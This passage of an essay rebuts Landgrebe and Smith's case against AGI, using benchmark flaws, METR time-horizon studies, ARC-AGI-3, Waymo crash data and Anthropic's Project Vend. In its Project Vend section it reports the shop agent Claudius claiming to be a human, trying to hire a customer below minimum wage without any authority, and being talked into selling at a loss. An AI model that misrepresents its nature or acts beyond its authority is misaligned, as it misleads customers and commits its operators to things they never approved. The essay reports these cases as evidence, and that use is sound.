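Step 3 is also doubtful, because engineers can build things whose behaviour they can't predict with a mathematical model. Saba gives the example of programs that rewrite themselves as they run. Because of the halting problem, no general method can predict what all such programs will do, but they are easy to write and they run on ordinary computers. Training a neural network is similar. Engineers choose the data, the design and the score to improve, but they often have to test the trained network to find out what it can do.

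Rapaport's other main objection is that Landgrebe and Smith demand perfection. He asks why self-driving cars should need the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, as they claim in the book, when human drivers are far from perfect. He also argues that a model has to leave things out to be useful, because an agent that tried to consider everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

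The complaint is fair about the cars, but not about the argument as a whole. Landgrebe and Smith ask for "synoptic and adequate" models, which they explain must be good enough for engineers to build a system that meets the requirements for emulating intelligence. That standard can be lower than perfection. But the argument then depends on how good a model has to be, and a machine could meet the requirements without modelling the whole brain.

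Language is a test of how good an incomplete model can be. According to Rapaport, the book treats mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI. It also says that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately to any conversation as a whole. ChatGPT appeared a few months after the book, and chatbots now hold long conversations on almost any subject, having learned to do so mainly from text people had already written. Landgrebe and Smith can still deny that this is mastery, because chatbots make mistakes and may not understand what they write. The 2026 paper describes language models as partial models of a complex system that get syntax mostly right. But engineers collected far more useful data than the book thought possible, so the book's judgement about what models can't do was too confident in at least one important case.

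### Coping without preparation

Even if a machine doesn't have to model a brain, it still has to act in a messy world. Jonathan Simon identifies a second argument based on this, which he traces mainly to the 2021 paper in which Landgrebe and Smith rejected reward-based definitions of intelligence. According to this argument, people cope with complex systems such as the weather and the stock market, but a machine could do so only by modelling them adequately, which it can't do.

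He replies that "cope" has two meanings. If coping means doing as well as someone with an adequate model would, people don't cope with hurricanes or market crashes, which regularly surprise them. If it means getting by with rough and often faulty approximations, people do cope. But machines can use approximations too, and computer models are among the best tools people have for coping with hurricanes.

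In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody can model complex non-ergodic processes mathematically, but that the human brain can respond to them adequately "without any preparation". They call this ability intelligence.

Taken literally, this is wrong. A nurse who meets a disease she has never seen has years of training. She knows what a fever is, how infections spread and when to call a doctor. As a child she learned to talk and to read faces, and evolution had prepared her brain to learn such things. A newborn baby has much less preparation and couldn't do the nurse's job.

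Landgrebe and Smith may mean only that people can respond well to a situation they haven't met before. That is true, but it is also true of some machines. A route planner can handle a list of cities that nobody has given it before, and chess programs often have to play from new positions. People may well be better at handling new kinds of situation, especially after seeing only a few examples. That would be a difference of degree, which researchers can measure and try to reduce.

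The model f in the formula for training error could just as well be a brain that has learned from its first 30 years and now has to deal with the next year. If a changing world makes past experience worthless for a machine, it should do the same for a person. Landgrebe and Smith need to explain how brains avoid this problem, and the phrase "without any preparation" only describes them avoiding it.

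One possible reason is that the brain is a complex system and a computer program is not. Jonathan Simon gives two replies to this fallback. First, a machine has to match human intelligence, which may not require matching human complexity. Second, some programs arguably have the marks of a complex system. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few fixed rules, and the patterns they form can move, grow and interact. A neural network in training changes constantly, and it can get stuck in one region of its possible states, as a non-ergodic system does. These examples fit some marks better than others. It is hard to say, for example, what it would mean for several basic forces to act inside the Game of Life, though nobody has shown that intelligence depends on that mark.

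Landgrebe and Smith also argue that much of human intelligence is practical skill, which operates below consciousness, and that no training data for it could ever exist. People find it hard to write down how they ride a bicycle, but a child learns to ride by trying, wobbling and correcting herself, not from a written description. A robot that practised in the same way would produce its own data.

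### The evidence from benchmarks

A different kind of reply, based on test scores, is that AI systems keep getting better at tasks that seem to need intelligence. It isn't meant to prove that AGI is possible. Landgrebe and Smith answer that many of the tests are faulty. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, in which AI systems have to fix real programming problems from public software projects, and each project's own tests check whether the fix works. The best systems were scoring about 80%.

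In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting this score. Its researchers had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed to solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of the tests rejected solutions that worked. The researchers also found that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which strongly suggests that those solutions were in their training data.

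These two faults distort the scores in opposite directions, because a model that remembers a solution scores too high and a model whose correct solution fails a bad test scores too low. So the 59.4% figure is not evidence that models are weak programmers. It also can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that were difficult for models, where faulty tests were more likely to turn up.

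Landgrebe and Smith then discuss SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark designed to avoid contamination by using code that is less likely to be in models' training data. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it was released in 2025, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. They sensibly warn that the new tasks were also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap.

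A later system scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, up from 23%, so the first scores showed what the models of 2025 could do rather than a lasting limit. The higher score isn't precise either, because OpenAI has since found that many of this benchmark's tasks are broken too.

The paper gives similar evidence about other tests. When researchers hid a wrong answer from a multiple-choice question, some commercial models could guess it, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the question before. A review of 55 studies found no consistently reliable way to detect whether a model has already seen a test's questions. AI systems that grade other systems' answers tend to prefer longer ones. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result.

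That last practice can raise a score without improving anything. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and luck moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 15 points too high on average.

Landgrebe and Smith connect this to Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They also complain that AI-written code causes too many errors when companies use it, and mention outages at Amazon in March 2026. In the same footnote, they say language models are very effective for programming if people carefully review their output. Being this effective, even with review, is a considerable achievement for partial models of a complex system.

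Landgrebe and Smith don't treat faulty benchmarks as proof of their thesis because, they write, a bad test can't show whether an ability is present. They also accept that models continue to make measurable, though more modest, progress on tests designed to resist contamination.

### The test they propose

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith describe the kind of test they would trust. It would use data from non-ergodic processes, keep that data out of training, renew it continuously, and prevent developers from tuning their systems to it. They predict that machines will fail because machines can't cope with sequences of tokens (words or parts of words) that weren't in their training data.

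Read literally, this prediction has already failed. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> possible ten-token sequences, and no training set could contain more than a tiny fraction of them. Chatbots regularly receive sentences that nobody has written before, and they usually respond sensibly. The paper cites *The Illusion of Thinking* as support, but one of the puzzles in that study was the Tower of Hanoi, whose solution is in many textbooks.

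A more interesting version of the prediction is that machines will fail at new kinds of task, not just new strings of words. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover, tests something close to this. Landgrebe and Smith might not accept success there as a counterexample, since they dismiss AI's victories at Go on the grounds that the game is a confined setting with fixed rules. If they didn't, they would have to specify a task that is messy enough to count, that people can do without special preparation, and that has a clear enough result for everyone to agree on whether a machine has done it.

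## AI agents and driverless cars on messy tasks

Nobody has run the test that Landgrebe and Smith propose, but AI systems already do work that is messier than a board game. They write software for real projects, learn games that nobody has explained to them, drive through cities and, in one case, run a small shop. This work can't settle whether AGI is possible, but it provides evidence of how much mess worsens a machine's performance, and whether that effect shrinks as machines improve.

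### Sixteen kinds of mess

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures what AI agents can do by how long the same work takes people. An agent here is a language model inside a program that lets it use a computer. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on most of 170 tasks, nearly all in software, and gave the same tasks to agents. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the agent completes half the time. For OpenAI's o3, one of the newest models in the study, this was about 110 minutes.

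A program scored every task automatically, which is rarely possible in ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues therefore rated the tasks that take people a minute or more for messiness, with one point for each of 16 features. These include:

- the environment changes even if the agent does nothing;
- an early mistake can permanently lower the result;
- the agent has a limited supply of something it needs, such as guesses;
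- an opponent will exploit any weakness;
- the instructions leave out some of what counts towards the score;
- the agent has no easy way to check its answer as it works;
- the agent has to find out things that nobody could expect it to know already.

A nurse's shift on a hospital ward would score points on most of these. The tasks in the study averaged 3.2 out of 16, and none scored more than 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

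Each extra point of messiness lowered the agents' success rate by about 8.1 percentage points, compared with what the length of the task alone would predict. An agent that succeeded half the time on a task of average messiness would succeed about 34% of the time on one that scored two points higher. If the trend continued in a straight line, its success rate would reach zero at a score of about 9.4, near the bottom of the range for a research paper. But nobody tested tasks that messy, and Kwa and colleagues offer the straight line only as a rough guide.

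Progress, however, was about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. If machines could not overcome mess, success on the messier tasks should have levelled off, but Kwa and colleagues found no sign of this. They tested only mildly messy tasks, so there could still be a barrier at higher levels of mess.

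The penalty of 8.1 points may also be too high. Kwa and colleagues chose the 16 features partly because they expected models of the time to struggle with them, but messiness that slows people down may not make a task harder for a model. In one experiment, they gave meaningless names to the files and folders in a task that involved finding a fact in a set of documents. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, failed to find it because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more widely. This was only one task, but it shows how hard it is to predict what will make a task harder for a model.

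Agents now make some kinds of mistakes less often. A 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 sampled failures. The newer model o1 did so in only two of 32 and more often gave up too early, though it was also failing at harder tasks. Agents still tended to guess how a tool worked before reading its instructions.

### What a time horizon measures

Kwa and colleagues calculate the time horizon by fitting a curve to an agent's results. The curve gives the probability that the agent will succeed at a task that takes people a time t:

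p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies METR's data, lists these values for three recent models:

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
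| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

Claude Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons imply a β of about 0.6. The curve predicts success on 94% of tasks that take a person eight minutes and 33% of those that take 40 hours. Its 50% horizon is about twice that of GPT-5.2, but its 80% horizon is almost the same. The 80% horizon matters more to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

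The intervals are wide because METR has few long tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task set. METR could therefore say only that the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026, was at least 16 hours.

The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

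Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equal steps in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

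*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the writer Ramez Naam, objects more broadly that researchers need tasks a program can mark as right or wrong, so they tend to leave out the messiest work. In data from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam finds that AI completes much shorter tasks than METR's chart suggests. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart predicted. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts based on the chart alone, but it is weaker evidence of a permanent limit, since ability at messy work was still growing.

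METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises them from a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models are weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

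A likely reason is how companies train these models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, has worked best in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Designing a useful test is an ill-structured problem, like designing a house, so METR's result is good evidence that such problems are still harder for AI than well-structured ones. But it is a first score on a new kind of task, and such scores have sometimes risen very quickly.

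### Code that passes its tests

Even in software, passing a test is different from doing the job well. A program can check whether a code change fixes a bug, but the people who maintain the code also want the change to be readable and to fit in with the rest of the project.

METR (2026) measured this difference on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in which OpenAI found faulty tests. Four people who maintain three of the benchmark's software projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed the automatic tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would therefore get 50%.

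With this adjustment, the reviewers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with human reviewers than with the automatic tests. Some of the rejected code was only badly written, but some broke other parts of the project or failed to fix the fault.

The failures became less serious in newer models. Claude 4 Opus had only slightly more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were only poor style, where the older model would have failed the tests. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved code quality. METR found weak evidence that reviewers' acceptance rates rose more slowly than test scores. Among models that were the best of their time, the difference was well within the margin of error.

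METR explicitly does not claim to have found a fundamental limit. Each agent had one attempt, while a human developer can usually respond to a reviewer's comments and try again. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025.

Some of the difficulty comes from not knowing the project. In a small experiment with METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same faults, and that AI agents did about as well as one would predict from the contractors' times. One job, which involved writing simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half. AI agents failed at it in all 30 attempts. People can also find ordinary work very messy until they learn how a particular workplace operates, and an agent would need some way to learn this too.

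### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of video games that tests how quickly an agent can learn something new (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out both by playing.

The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. The player needs only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that things can fall, and that some objects pursue goals. Except on the easy opening levels, a player acting at random should clear a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Success depends on recognising which discoveries are useful, as it did for the robot that had to open a coconut with an engine block.

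Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two completed every level the first time they saw the game. The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that some people can solve each one. A typical person may not be able to solve them all.

The score for each level depends on the number of moves:

S = min(1.15, h / a)<sup>2</sup>

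Here a is the number of moves the AI took, and h is the number taken by a fairly efficient person, one who did as well as or slightly better than the median of those who cleared the level. An AI that takes twice as many moves as this person scores 25% on that level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total, so an agent that cleared only the first level of every such game, as efficiently as people, would score 6.7%.

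When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two scores came from different harnesses, the programs that show a model the game, pass on its moves and determine what it can remember. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. The Provider Adapter harness let Astra use features that OpenAI had designed for managing context, the record of earlier events that the model can refer to. In a game that has to be learned by experiment, a model that loses track of an earlier result may have to repeat the experiment, and every extra move lowers its score.

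The gap in ability may also be smaller than it looks, because the formula squares the ratio of moves. If Astra had cleared every level and been equally inefficient on all of them, a score of 62.7% would mean it took only about 26% more moves than the human standard.

The score of 62.7% is the better one for comparing models. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) points out that changing what an agent can see or do creates a different environment, even if the underlying game is the same. A harness can also be misleading. In an earlier experiment by the foundation, researchers built harnesses around a few public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game from 0.0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The improvement came from strategies that people had put into the harness.

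The 99.9% score is also relevant to whether a machine can learn unfamiliar games. AGI doesn't have to be a language model alone, and people use their memories when they play. The score would be much less impressive if OpenAI had tuned its features to these games, but a general way of managing memory is a legitimate part of a machine. The foundation itself predicted in the spring that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up in companies' own systems.

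Training might explain some of the improvement. The foundation believes that companies' models had seen many puzzles like those in its earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' numbering of colours without being told about it. A company could also invent thousands of games like those in ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them. The foundation made its private games unlike the public ones to reduce this advantage, but it can't see how companies train their models.

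AI systems went from almost complete failure to a high score within six months. This makes it hard to argue that a machine can act only on goals and rules that somebody has given it. But the games are tidy in other ways, since nothing changes while the player is thinking and every level has a definite way to win. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

### Driving among people

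City driving is an older and more open-ended problem. Traffic changes whether or not the driver acts, other people respond to what the driver does, and a mistake can kill someone. No driver could list everything that might appear in the road or compute the best response to it.

By the end of June 2026, robotaxis run by Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crash rates with estimates for people driving in the same areas:

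| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Over this distance, human drivers would have been in about 58 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, and Waymo's cars were in about three. The figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

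Waymo did this analysis and has an interest in the result. It uses crash reports that it must file with the US road safety regulator, and it publishes the data so others can check its work. The comparison still requires judgement. For example, Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and raises the human rate to allow for this. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

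An outside analysis, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, similarly reports that Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. This figure isn't directly comparable with Waymo's because it covers crashes that a driver would probably have had to report to the police, many of which injured nobody. The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* has published an earlier version of Waymo's analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles.

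The cars do better at some parts of driving than others. Compared with human drivers, they had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Places that are difficult for people don't seem to be especially difficult for the cars. The human rate of injury crashes is almost three times as high in San Francisco as in Los Angeles, while Waymo's rate is slightly lower in San Francisco.

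These results apply only to certain conditions. Waymo chooses where its cars operate, and the human crash rates used for comparison exclude freeways. All five areas have mild winters, so the results provide little evidence about driving on snow or ice.

People also still help the cars. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who analysed Waymo's first 7.14 million driverless miles, state that no human drives the cars, either on board or remotely. But the cars can request advice from Waymo's remote staff, for example about how to get past a blocked road. The crash rates therefore don't show how well the cars would do without human help.

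As the service has grown, the cars' safety advantage over human drivers has stayed about the same. Kusano and colleagues found 85% fewer injury crashes by October 2023, compared with 82% fewer by June 2026. Between those dates, the total distance driven grew 38-fold, and the service spread to Austin and Atlanta. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports 94% fewer serious crashes up to March 2026, almost the same as the 95% three months later. Relative to human drivers, failures didn't clearly become rarer, but they also didn't become more common as the cars met new streets and millions of new situations.

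Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, even though they lack the proof-like reliability that Landgrebe and Smith demand. They handle traffic by continually observing and correcting, much as a person does when balancing a broom. This is strong evidence that a machine can act competently in an open environment without computing the best action, but only weak evidence for AGI, because Waymo's engineers have worked for many years on this single task and a robotaxi can't do anything else.

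### A shop run by a language model

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, took the opposite approach and gave a general-purpose language model a job that nobody had trained it for. Anthropic says the job was to run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payments. The model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office's messaging system, under the name Claudius. In *Project Vend*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes its instructions, which were to make a profit, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

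This job was messy by METR's criteria because money was limited, demand kept changing, Claudius could not easily undo a bad sale, and some customers tried to trick it. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the first version lost money. Employees persuaded Claudius to sell them goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a large loss. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

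For the second version, Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave Claudius better tools. It could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request, whereas previously it had tended to promise a low price and fast delivery without checking. These changes largely eliminated weeks when the shop lost money, and it expanded to New York and London.

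A second AI agent, which acted as Claudius's manager, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it started, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suggests that the manager had the same blind spots as Claudius because both ran on the same model. An agent with a separate job, designing and ordering custom clothing, helped Claudius more.

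Several weaknesses remained:

- An employee offered to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to agree until someone told them that a US law of 1958 bans such contracts.
- When a customer reported thefts, Claudius tried to hire that customer as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone.
- During a vote on a name for the manager, an employee persuaded Claudius without any evidence that many colleagues supported his choice. Claudius ended up announcing that another employee had become the real head of the business.

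Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* also found ways to get free goods when Anthropic let them test the system. People still had to deliver the stock, fill the shelves and intervene when the agents ran into problems like these.

The failures shrank, but the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from better models. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions at the same time, and customers grew tired of asking for discounts. Both versions used models from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of what later models could do.

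Anthropic suspects that many of the mistakes came from training the models to be helpful, which made them act more like a friend than a trader. If so, the mistakes show how a heuristic can suit one setting and not another. Agreeing with people usually works well for a chatbot, but a shopkeeper who agrees to give customers free tungsten loses money. Human shopkeepers also have to learn when to refuse. Few of them would know the law on onion contracts, but most would realize that a vote on a name had not appointed a new boss.

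Claudius was much worse at running a shop than Waymo's cars are at driving, but its modest success is more relevant to generality. Anthropic did not train a special model to run the shop, and the same models could also write software and answer questions on almost any subject. With better tools and a few procedures, they could handle most of an ordinary day's trade. Their main remaining weakness was poor judgement about when someone was taking advantage of them.
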